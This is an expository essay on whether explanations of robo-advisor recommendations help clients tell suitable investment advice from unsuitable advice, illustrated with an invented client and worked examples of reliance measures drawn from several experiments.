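# Do explanations of automated financial advice help people reject bad advice, or only make them accept more of it?

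## What robo-advisors recommend and how they explain it

A robo-advisor is software that turns a client's answers to a questionnaire into an investment recommendation, with little or no human involvement. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, describe robo-advice as low-cost and typically based on individual characteristics such as attitude to risk. Some services leave the client to act on the recommendation, while others also manage the portfolio. Many also explain the recommendation with a chart, a list of the facts that influenced it or a few lines of text.

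Anna, an invented client, earns €48,000 a year and has €40,000 in savings. She tells a robo-advisor that she will need the money in two years to buy a flat, and that she could make up a small shortfall from her salary but not a large one. She also ticks a box saying she stays calm when markets fall. The robo-advisor recommends a portfolio with 70% in shares and 30% in bonds, and explains that a growth portfolio suits her because she has a steady income and is comfortable with market swings. Both facts are true, but the explanation doesn't mention her plan to buy a flat. If shares fell by 30% before she bought it and bonds held their value, she would lose €8,400. Researchers study whether explanations like this help clients like Anna notice that a portfolio does not fit, or only make them readier to accept it.

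### From questionnaire to contract

*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026), which reports a field trial on a leading French robo-advisor, describes how a client uses the platform. She registers with an email address, starts an investment simulation and fills in a questionnaire. It covers her income, wealth and capacity to save, the amount she wants to invest, how long she can leave it, how likely she is to need it early, her aims, her tolerance for risk and her knowledge of finance. An algorithm combines her answers into a risk score, using weights the platform has fixed in advance. The scoring is not linear, so a small change in one answer may not change the score proportionally.

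On the platform's main product, a tax-efficient savings plan, the score runs from 2 to 10 and alone determines the client's portfolio.

| Risk score | Capital-protected funds (%) | Bonds (%) | Shares (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 7 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 8 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| 9 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

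On this scale, each step up to a score of 6 moves money out of capital protection. At 6 none is left there, and higher scores only move money from bonds into shares. A client with a score in the middle of the range might reasonably think she is taking a moderate risk, although all her money is exposed to the markets. Anna's portfolio has a score of 8. With a score of 2, the same fall in share prices would cost her €1,800.

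After seeing her score and portfolio, the client can confirm them or choose a different profile from a "Modify" panel, which shows the other profiles and their allocations side by side. If the platform gives any reasons, they appear at this point. She then submits the legal documents and signs the contract.

Salo-Lahti (2022), in *Good or Bad Robots?*, notes that a client may need only a few moments to complete an initial questionnaire, and counts this speed as both an attraction and a risk, since people can rush into an unsuitable investment. Naveed, Stevens and Kern, in *Explainable Robo-Advisors*, point out that clients can ask a human adviser for clarification but not a robo-advisor. The on-screen explanation therefore often has to provide the clarification that a human adviser would.

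### What makes advice good or bad

The usual legal standard for advice is suitability, which means that the recommendation must fit the particular client. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), which the EU's securities-markets supervisor wrote to clarify the main EU law on investment services, treat suitability as a process in which the firm collects information about the client and then assesses whether a product suits her. The relevant facts include her age, job security, family situation and any large upcoming payment, such as a property purchase. The firm remains responsible for the assessment even if its robo-advisor has a "Modify" button, and ESMA tells firms not to give clients the impression that they themselves decide what is suitable.

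*On the Explainability of Financial Robo-Advice Systems* (Vilone, Sovrano and Lognoul, 2024) sets out the conditions for suitable advice under EU rules. The advice must meet the client's objectives, including her tolerance for risk, and she must be financially able to bear the risks and know enough to understand them. A reform deal would have dropped the check on knowledge and experience for simple, low-cost products (A&O Shearman, *Council of EU and EP reach provisional agreement*), but the European Parliament voted the directive down in November 2026 (Mulder, 2026, *EU Friday*). Anna's tolerance for risk is higher than her ability to bear it. She is calm about falling markets, but a 21% loss would cost her the flat.

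Bad advice is a recommendation that does not fit the client's stated situation, or that rests on wrong data or faulty logic. It can arise in several ways, and some are easier for a client to spot than others.

Wrong input is the most obvious kind of error. Anna might type 20 years where she meant 2, or misread a question. Gaspar and colleagues, whose work Vilone and colleagues summarise, found that robo-advisors' questionnaires often appear vague and that the firms seldom disclose how they use the answers. Salo-Lahti adds that clients do not always realise how their answers affect the advice, so they may not take much care over a question that decides the outcome. But Anna can check for this kind of error. If the screen shows her horizon as 20 years, she will know that it is wrong.

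Faulty logic is harder to catch, because every fact on the screen may be right. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, created examples of it for an experiment on credit decisions. One invented applicant earned £180,000 a year and was using 11% of the available credit, yet the algorithm rejected the application solely because of the number of debt-collection accounts. Another earned £280,000, but the algorithm did not factor in the income. Participants could check a wrong entry against the applicant's profile, but in these two cases they had to judge whether the reasoning was sound. Anna's portfolio has the same fault as the second decision, because the robo-advisor collected the fact about the flat but left it out of the calculation.

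A conflict of interest can make advice bad even when the data and the risk score are right. The robo-advisor might give Anna a cautious portfolio but fill it with funds that pay the firm a commission, when cheaper funds would do the same job. Salo-Lahti warns that a tool may look free while commercial motives shape which products it recommends. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) list fee structures and default settings among the ways priorities get built into software such as robo-advisors, ad blockers, spam filters and platform recommender systems. An explanation of the risk score would not show why the robo-advisor chose those funds, because the score did not affect that choice.

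Advice can also fit a client poorly without anyone having made a mistake, because the service is too coarse. The most cautious of the nine portfolios on the French scale has 15% in shares, which is too much for a client who must have every euro back in six months. Scherer and colleagues, also summarised by Vilone and colleagues, gathered 243,000 pairs of investor characteristics and recommended portfolios from 16 German robo-advisors. They found that individualisation was limited and that the robo-advisors largely left out relevant matters such as "shadow assets", the wealth a client has outside the portfolio. An explanation can describe such a calculation accurately without showing the client what it left out.

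This list leaves out later losses because one outcome, among the many that were possible on the day of the advice, reveals little about whether the risk was right for the person who took it. Suppose a colleague of Anna's, who is the same age and saving for retirement, also receives a score of 8, and shares fall by 30% the following year. The advice was still sound, because the colleague knew the risk and has thirty years to wait for a recovery. If shares rise instead, Anna makes money on a portfolio that she should never have held. The outcome also comes too late to help Anna decide. Naveed and colleagues contrast financial recommendations with film recommendations, which a viewer can judge by watching the film; the quality of an investment recommendation may only become clear after years. Anna has to decide using the recommendation, the reasons given for it and her knowledge of her own life.

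### Kinds of explanation

The experiments on explained advice use "explanation" to mean different things, which causes some of their disagreements. A feature-based explanation lists which facts about the client drove the recommendation, and how strongly. Anna's might read: "Your attitude to risk raised your score the most, your income raised it somewhat, and your age made little difference." To find the fault, she has to notice that the flat is not on the list. The same content can take different forms. *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* (Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell, 2023) compares a more textual version, which it calls "dialogic", with a more visual one.

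A data-centric explanation covers the available information, whether or not the algorithm used it. Anna's might read: "We hold your age, income, savings, attitude to risk and plan to buy a flat, all from your questionnaire." The version that Belton and colleagues tested also gave the source of each item and the average among past applicants. Seeing the flat listed, Anna may wonder why her portfolio is so heavy in shares when she is about to buy, or she may take the listing as a sign that the robo-advisor has allowed for the purchase.

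A decision rule gives the conditions that produced the result: "Clients under 40 who earn more than €45,000 and stay calm when markets fall receive a score of 8." Anna can confirm that she meets every condition, but she can't tell from the rule whether it is sensible for someone with her plans.

The French platform's chart compared the client with similar clients by showing what is typical of people with a given score, on dimensions such as investment horizon, risk attitude and financial capacity. Put into words, Anna's chart would read, "Clients with a score of 8 usually invest for the long term and seldom need to withdraw early." This could alert her, because she is plainly not such a client, but only if she checks whether the description fits her instead of assuming that it does.

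Last, a rationale is a short passage in ordinary language that gives reasons for the recommendation, like the one Anna received: "You have a steady income and are comfortable with market swings, so a growth portfolio suits you." It is the easiest kind of explanation to read, and it gives the writer the most freedom to choose what to mention.

These kinds of explanation differ in how closely they can follow the actual calculation. If a robo-advisor uses fixed rules or weights, its designers can give an exact account by showing the rule that applied or the weight of each answer. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues describe the French chart as a faithful transformation of the real scoring logic, with no separate explanatory model in between. But the chart's bars are averages over everyone with the same score, so it can be faithful to the algorithm without showing how one client's own answers produced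 her result. A data-centric explanation can accurately list the data, but it does not describe the calculation.

When a model is too complex to read directly, developers reconstruct an explanation afterwards. One common method, LIME, makes many small changes to a client's data, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights are the explanation, and they hold only for clients with similar data. Another method, SHAP, uses game theory to divide the difference between the client's result and the average result among the inputs. If the average score were 6 and Anna's were 8, SHAP might attribute 1.5 points to her attitude to risk, 1 point to her income, and minus half a point to her age. Both methods produce feature-based explanations, which look to the client just like a printout of a model's real weights.

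Rationales vary most in how accurately they report the reasons for a recommendation. A firm can write a template that draws on the algorithm's true weights, and the rationale is then as accurate as the template. A general AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, generates its reasons as further text, which can be fluent but need not match whatever produced the recommendation. Vilone and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT 4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to advise three invented investors, observe that such tools can explain themselves and ask whether those explanations are enough. Even an accurate rationale may not help the client. The one Anna received may report exactly why the algorithm gave her an 8, even though the 8 is wrong.

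### Accepting advice and judging it

Reliance means acting on advice, while trust is an attitude towards the adviser. Anna may distrust the robo-advisor but confirm the portfolio anyway because she wants to be finished, or she may trust it and still open the "Modify" panel.

Suppose the firm corrects the scoring to count the flat, and Anna gets a score of 2 instead of 8. If she would accept the 2 and reject the 8, she shows appropriate reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. If she would accept either score, she shows compliance, which means following advice whatever its quality. Accepting the 8 is overreliance. Rejecting the 2 would be underreliance, which can also be harmful, for example if she then puts everything into shares on a friend's tip.

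An explanation that persuaded a hesitant Anna to accept the recommendation would help her if the score was 2 and harm her if it was 8, but the platform would record the same click in either case.

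## How studies tell appropriate reliance from compliance

Platforms can use click counts to calculate the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that clients accept unchanged. But a rise in this rate could come from better judgement or from more compliance. Researchers can tell these apart only if they know which recommendations were bad and how clients responded to them.

### A worked example

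Suppose a robo-advisor makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 suit the client and 20 do not. Researchers show them to three similar groups of clients. One group sees no explanation, one sees explanation A and one sees explanation B. A decision is correct if the client accepts a suitable recommendation or rejects an unsuitable one.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
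| Suitable recommendations accepted (of 80) | 48 (60%) | 60 (75%) | 60 (75%) |
| Unsuitable recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 (40%) | 11 (55%) | 5 (25%) |
| Overall acceptance rate | 56% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 60 | 69 | 75 |
| Discrimination (percentage points) | 20 | 20 | 50 |

Explanation A raises acceptance of good and bad advice by the same 15 points, so discrimination, the gap between how often people accept good advice and how often they accept bad advice, stays at 20 points. Explanation B raises discrimination to 50 points. A firm that looked only at overall acceptance would still choose A. If the researchers had used only the 80 suitable recommendations, they would have recorded 75% acceptance for both explanations and could not have told them apart.

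People with the same acceptance rate can also differ widely in accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI system is right two-thirds of the time and people accept two-thirds of its recommendations. Their final accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they accept. Likewise, the 71% acceptance rate under explanation A is consistent with anywhere from 51 to 91 correct decisions.

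Counting correct decisions is better, but it can still mislead. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that accuracy can rise solely because people follow more recommendations. Correct decisions rise from 60 to 69 with explanation A for this reason, since most of the advice is good. If half the recommendations were bad and clients accepted good and bad advice at the same rates as before, they would make 60% of decisions correctly with A or with no explanation, and 75% with B. In the original example, a client who accepted everything without reading it would make 80 correct decisions, more than clients make with B.

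Whether that client does best depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Compared with no explanation, A leads clients to accept 12 more suitable recommendations and 3 more unsuitable ones. Clients make more correct decisions with A, but they end up worse off if accepting an unsuitable portfolio does more than four times as much harm as accepting a suitable one does good.

### Discrimination and readiness to accept

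Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well a client tells good advice from bad and how readily she accepts advice in general. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI recommendations. In this model, each recommendation leaves the client with an impression of how well it fits. Good advice tends to leave a better impression than bad advice, but some bad advice leaves a better impression than some good advice. She accepts a recommendation if her impression is above some threshold.

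The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the average impressions that good and bad advice leave, in standard deviations. The measure c gives the position of the threshold:

d′ = z(share of good advice accepted) − z(share of bad advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of good advice accepted) + z(share of bad advice accepted)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.674 and 25% becomes −0.674. A client who cannot tell good advice from bad has a d′ of 0. In the worked example, d′ is 0.51 without an explanation, 0.55 with A and 1.35 with B. A negative c means the client leans towards accepting advice. In the example, c is 0 without an explanation and with B, but −0.40 with A. Explanation A therefore makes clients readier to accept advice and hardly changes their ability to tell good advice from bad.

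*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which uses the same theory to score how well people check AI output, treats overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes. Anna, who could lose her flat, should set a stricter threshold than someone investing spare cash. The paper also covers what to do when a participant sees only two bad recommendations and rejects both, which makes her acceptance rate for bad advice 0 and z infinite. The usual remedy is to add one half to the number accepted and one to the number shown, which turns 0 out of 2 into 0.5 out of 3, or about 17%.

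Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake reviews. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was correct and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These rates correspond to a d′ (ability to tell correct advice from wrong) of only about 0.43 and a c (tendency to reject advice) of about 0.63, which suggests that people rejected wrong advice mostly because they seldom changed their answers. Four of the datasets also included explained advice, in 16 variants, but Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in either measure when the AI gave explanations.

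### Comparing choices before and after advice

When the choice is a number, such as the percentage to hold in shares, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final choice − initial choice) ÷ (advice − initial choice)

Suppose Anna plans to put 20% of her money in shares, the robo-advisor recommends 70%, and she settles on 45%. She has moved 25 of the 50 percentage points between her plan and the recommendation, so the weight she gives the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it fully. Studies of real investors sometimes use a similar measure, the share of a recommended change that is made in the client's portfolio.

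*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. An explanation that only made a robo-advisor sound more competent might therefore also raise the weight of advice. The weight also doesn't measure whether a choice was good, since Anna's weight of 0.5 took her further from a suitable portfolio. To measure how well people discriminate between good and bad advice, researchers have to average the weight separately for each.

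For choices between two answers, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a pair of rates. Both compare the person's answer before the advice with the answer afterwards:

relative AI reliance = times the person switches to correct advice ÷ times the person starts out wrong and receives correct advice

relative self-reliance = times the person keeps a correct answer ÷ times the person starts out right and receives wrong advice

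Both rates exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. If Anna already wanted 70% in shares, her accepting that portfolio would not show that the robo-advisor had influenced her.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure in an online experiment in which 200 participants, one of whom was later excluded, judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After two practice reviews, each participant judged 16 more, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's verdict. Participants received a fixed payment plus 12 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also saw a feature-based explanation, in which LIME highlighted the words that most influenced the verdict and showed whether each suggested a genuine or a fake review. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half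 of them.

Participants whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time without explanations and 38.9% of the time with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Participants whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 71.9% of the time without explanations and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points after advice without explanations and rose by 2.5 points after advice with them.

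Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced underreliance without increasing overreliance. The 71.9% is doubtful evidence for their other claim, that people could recognise wrong advice. Participants without explanations kept a correct answer 71.9% of the time and gave it up to follow wrong advice the other 28.1%. They followed correct advice almost equally often (29.6%), so they barely distinguished the two. With explanations, the gap grew from about 1.5 points to about 8, and d′ rose from 0.04 to 0.23. The improvement is small, and each participant contributed only about four cases to each rate.

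The task may also have made it hard for explanations to help. People are only slightly better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, so they had little knowledge to check the highlighted words against. Anna, by contrast, knows more about her own plans than the robo-advisor does. The two-step procedure also matters, because people may be reluctant to change an answer they have committed to. Clients on the French platform see a recommended portfolio without first naming one of their own, so a study that asked them to name one first would change the decision it was meant to measure.

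### Measuring what the mistakes cost

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a different objection, that calling every accepted error "overreliance" confuses two problems. A person may follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, or may follow it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. They define the reliance level as the probability that someone chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own, and compare her score with the scores of an imaginary, perfectly rational decision-maker.

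The calculation uses four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI and always following one's own judgement.
- The benchmark is what the rational decision-maker would score by choosing the better option case by case, using all the available information.
- The constrained benchmark is what she would score if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but could choose the best cases in which to do so.
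- The last is the real person's own score.

From these come the two losses:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − real score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

In the worked example, suppose that clients who reject a suitable recommendation always choose something worse, that those who reject an unsuitable one always choose something suitable, and that each correct decision earns one point. If the clients have enough information to sort all 100 recommendations correctly, the benchmark is 100 points. The baseline, accepting everything, is 80.

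| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real score | 60 | 69 | 75 |
| Constrained benchmark | 76 | 91 | 85 |
| Reliance loss | 1.20 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

Under explanation A, clients lose less by rejecting too many recommendations but more by accepting the wrong ones. Under explanation B, both losses fall. In all three groups the losses add up to more than 1, so clients would have scored better by accepting every recommendation. That could change under a scoring rule that penalized bad portfolios more heavily.

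Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse three earlier experiments, and for one of them they reached a different explanation of the results. In that experiment, Bansal and colleagues had given people AI help with multiple-choice questions from the US law-school admission test. They suspected that explanations failed to improve results because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this worsened their results very little. Following it on the wrong questions did more harm. Telling people to be more sceptical in general would therefore not have helped much, but helping them see which answers were likely to be wrong might have.

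The method treats the decision as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's, so it doesn't account for investment clients who use a "Modify" panel to choose a portfolio that is neither.

### What researchers usually measure

Researchers have not settled on one of these measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, most of them from 2023 to 2025. They excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind, so these 22 are among the more careful ones. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measure of how often people switch to correct advice, and 9 used the rate of keeping a correct answer. Participants in 20 studies were lay people or online crowd workers, and 7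 studies used a simulated AI. The tasks included loan approval and income prediction, but none involved recommending investments.

Many of the studies also asked people about their trust or confidence. The answers can show whether clients like a service and feel they understand it, which may determine whether they use it at all. But they are a poor guide to whether clients can tell good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis note that people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Schoeffer and colleagues add that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

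In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was almost the same with and without explanations (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale), but people's behaviour differed. Participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to correct advice, but also to give up a correct answer for wrong advice. Using higher trust as the measure of success would therefore have counted some compliance as improvement. Belton and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy in their UK credit experiment and found that confidence can mislead in the same way.

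Stated intentions are closer to behaviour, but they usually concern the service as a whole. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial decisions, asked participants how willing they would be to rely on the system for later tasks. The paper distinguishes this "intended reliance" from accepting particular recommendations. Anna could sincerely say she would use a robo-advisor again and then either accept or reject a portfolio that ignored her flat. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) calls for measuring objective performance and recovery from errors alongside trust and confidence. Its first study also shows the AI's prediction and its explanation at separate stages, so that researchers can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

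### Deciding which financial advice is bad

All the behavioural measures of discrimination require researchers to know the right answer. They know whether a hotel review is genuine or fake, but a portfolio often has no single right answer. On the French scale, a score of 2 would suit Anna and a score of 8 would not, but two competent advisers might disagree about a 3 or a 4. If researchers mark only the 2 as correct, they will count a reasonable choice as an error.

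Studies can avoid this problem by accepting a range of portfolios as suitable and testing only recommendations that are clearly outside it. They can also use options that are worse by any standard, such as a fund that holds the same investments as another but charges more. Both methods give a defensible basis for classifying advice as bad, but they make the errors more obvious than many real ones. A client who rejects advice to put all her money in shares when she needs it next month may still fail to notice that a portfolio is moderately too risky.

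Later returns are not a reliable way to determine which advice was good, because they come late and depend on luck. Guo and colleagues draw on a distinction between outcome-graded reliance, which judges a decision by whether the advice turned out to be right, and strategy-graded reliance, which judges it by what the person could expect when she decided. Researchers can apply the second standard on the day of the decision, provided they can say what a well-informed person in the client's position should have expected.

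Studies also need enough bad advice to test whether people reject it. A firm that must give suitable advice cannot recommend unsuitable portfolios to real clients to see who objects. A field trial can therefore show how explanations affect acceptance among real investors, but usually not whether those investors would catch a planted error. Researchers mostly plant errors in experiments with invented cases, as Belton and colleagues did with their credit applicants.

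Invented cases also change the task. A participant who judges a portfolio for a fictional Anna learns about the flat from a short description, where it may stand out as an obvious clue. The real Anna has known about it for months but may not think of it while looking at a chart of her risk score. Participants who keep disagreeing with an adviser may also become wary of it. Schemmer and colleagues made half the advice wrong so that they would have enough cases to analyse, whereas Anna sees one recommendation, from a service that has given her no reason to expect a mistake.

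## The view that explanations help people judge advice

People who think explanations improve judgement argue that clients can check a robo-advisor's reasons against what they know about themselves. A robo-advisor can compare far more portfolios than its client can, but its information about her is limited to her questionnaire answers. Even if she knows little about portfolios, she can notice when a reason conflicts with a fact that the robo-advisor never had or never used.

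European law requires firms to explain why they recommend a life-insurance plan by reference to the client's characteristics, so that the client can make a "fully informed decision". Bertrand and colleagues tested whether explanations achieve this aim in their Robex experiment. Designers of explainable AI want users to know when to doubt a system as well as when to believe it. According to Rogha's *Explain to Decide* (2023), DARPA, the US defence research agency, defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Rogha adds that people and AI models might make better decisions together than either would alone, because the models add speed and consistency while people understand the context.

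### From reading to rejecting

For an explanation to protect Anna from a bad portfolio, she has to complete five steps.

| Step | What must hold | How Anna could fail |
|---|---|---|
| She reads the reasons | They appear before she signs, and reading them seems worth the time | She confirms the portfolio to be finished |
| She understands them | The wording is clear, and she can tell what it leaves out | She takes "a growth portfolio suits you" to mean that the robo-advisor considered the flat |
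| She compares them with what she knows of herself | The reasons concern her own life, and the relevant facts come to mind | She agrees that her income is steady and doesn't think of the flat |
| She notices a mismatch | The explanation is true to the calculation and makes the fault visible | The fault is an omission, which is hard to see |
| She rejects the advice | She trusts her own judgement enough and has something better to choose | She feels uneasy but assumes the robo-advisor knows best |

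If 80% of the clients who reach each of the five steps complete it, only about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power) reject the bad advice because of the explanation. Even a very clear explanation therefore achieves little if clients don't read it or don't dare to act on it.

When the advice is good, the same comparison should reassure the client, because the reasons will match what she knows. The view therefore predicts that explanations will make clients better at telling good advice from bad, not just more sceptical.

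### When checking is worth the effort

In many experiments, people have accepted an AI's wrong answers at least as often with explanations as without them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this is not an inevitable result of how people think. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefits.

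Someone who receives an AI's answer can simply rely on it, which takes almost no effort. Or she can engage with the task, by working out her own answer or by verifying the AI's. Engaging costs time and mental effort, but it improves her chance of being right, which may bring money, professional success or satisfaction. She chooses whichever strategy seems to offer more, often without deliberating about it. In simplified form, she will check if:

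chance of catching an error × loss avoided > effort of checking

Suppose Anna thinks that one recommendation in 20 is unsuitable and that an unsuitable one would cost her €2,000. A reliable check is then worth €100 to her. She might not spend a weekend studying portfolios for that, but she would probably spend five minutes. An explanation helps if it shortens the check from a weekend to five minutes. It doesn't help if verifying it takes as long as choosing a portfolio herself. If she believes that the robo-advisor never makes mistakes, even a one-minute check will seem pointless to her.

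Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because the explanations saved people little work. For example, one AI estimated the calories in a photographed meal and explained its answer by listing the ingredients with their calories. Checking each ingredient took about as much effort as estimating the whole meal.

They tested their account in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50).

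Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting made no detectable difference on either, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help on medium mazes. On hard mazes, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. This fits the account, because solving a hard maze takes much longer than spotting a line through a wall.

The form of the explanation mattered too. Participants who received the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") had to trace it through the maze themselves, and they accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people with no explanation. Higher stakes also reduced overreliance in a study with 114 participants, where a correct answer earned either 50 cents or one cent.

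The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for completing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for completing it with an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. People therefore gave up more credits for the explanations that saved them more work.

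The largest reduction came from a version that turned the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. Although the group was tiny, the result supports the idea that people who notice a mistake will reject the suggestion, at least where the error is certain and they have nothing to lose by disagreeing. The result also depended on the interface marking the AI's mistakes, which a robo-advisor could do only if it could detect its own.

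Explanations should help people choose a portfolio, because most people find it hard, but the AI's advice was much easier to check in the mazes than it is for Anna. Participants could see both the route and the walls on the screen, whereas Anna's explanation doesn't mention the flat. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used "perfect" explanations, and that methods such as SHAP may not show whether a result is right. Participants also had reason to expect mistakes, unlike Anna, because they had practised with the AI, received immediate feedback and seen it get about one maze in five wrong.

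### Teaching investors what is in the black box

A firm can also teach clients how robo-advisors work before recommending anything. Some scholars argue that financial knowledge complements advice, since a client who can assess an adviser's quality can be more confident in a good one. Litterscheidt and Streich (2019), in *Financial Education and Advice*, registered a plan to test this in a laboratory with 200 students, who would earn a budget by working on a task and then invest it in three assets over four periods. The portfolio's final value would determine their pay. For a fee, they could hand some or all of the money to a robo-advisor, which would assess their attitude to risk, build a matching portfolio and rebalance it after each period. Half of the students would also learn the principles behind its algorithm.

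*Financial education and digital asset management* (Litterscheidt and Streich, 2020) reports that participants who received this information were more inclined to delegate. When they invested for themselves, they also diversified more and took less risk, even though they said they were less averse to risk.

The better diversification is good evidence that participants understood the lesson, because they applied it to their own decisions. The rise in delegation is harder to interpret. Participants may have recognised a good service, or the information may have reduced their algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm's even where the algorithm does better. To tell which, researchers would need to offer some participants a robo-advisor with a poor strategy or an excessive fee and see whether those given the information avoided it, but the registered design had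 only one robo-advisor.

### Whether clients understand explained advice

Other researchers test understanding directly. In *The Under-appreciated Regulatory Challenges posed by Algorithms in FinTech*, Deo (2021) built a replica robo-advisor that assigned 105 people, most of them in India, to risk categories and recommended mutual funds. Of these, 51 received explanations taken directly from a transparent model. The other 54 received explanations from a surrogate, a simpler model trained on a sample of a complex model's results to imitate it. The table shows the share of correct answers to questions about each explanation.

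| Explanation | Transparent model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of what drove the participant's own risk category | 66% | 64% |
| Text naming the main factors in the fund recommendation | 31% | 38% |
| Charts of each factor's overall importance | 80% | 53% |
| Decision tree | 77% | 83% |
| Detailed charts of how each factor affected risk categories | 67% | 34% |
| Detailed charts of how each factor affected fund ratings | 57% | 26% |

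Most people could follow most of the explanations from the transparent model, so understanding is an achievable step. Text did worst among these explanations, so words are not always easier to follow than charts. Getting people to read the explanations was also a problem. The survey took 45 minutes on average, longer than most clients would spend on a sign-up screen, and around one person in ten gave up at the detailed fund charts.

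In the transparent group, participants' ratings of their own understanding rose from 5.8 out of 10 after the first explanations to 7.7 after all of them. The surrogate group's ratings rose by less than one point. In the transparent group, 61% agreed that they trusted the system because of the explanations, compared with 55% in the surrogate group. These figures don't measure whether anyone would have turned down an unsuitable fund.

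One of Deo's results is relevant to whether people reject advice. About 30% of participants were unsure about their risk category because it seemed too high. They could change their investment aims or time horizon and see how the category changed, but only 10% of all participants changed any answers beyond what the survey required, and Deo attributes those changes to curiosity. Doubts about the advice seldom led people to act, although they had little reason to act with no real money at stake.

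### The illusion of understanding

People often believe they know how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found this with mechanical devices and natural phenomena such as tides, and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion among people who read explanations of an AI's predictions.

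Participants played a private lender on an invented lending platform. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default, and SHAP explanations showed which facts raised the risk (in red) or lowered it (in blue). They could load more requests or make up their own to see how the prediction changed. At several points they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. The average ratings of the 107 people who took part online were:

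| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 4.61 |
| After a test of their understanding | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

In the test, participants correctly answered an average of 2.66 of eight questions about the model's predictions, compared with 1.86 for guessing. The explanations had made them more confident, but after seeing their results, they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation.

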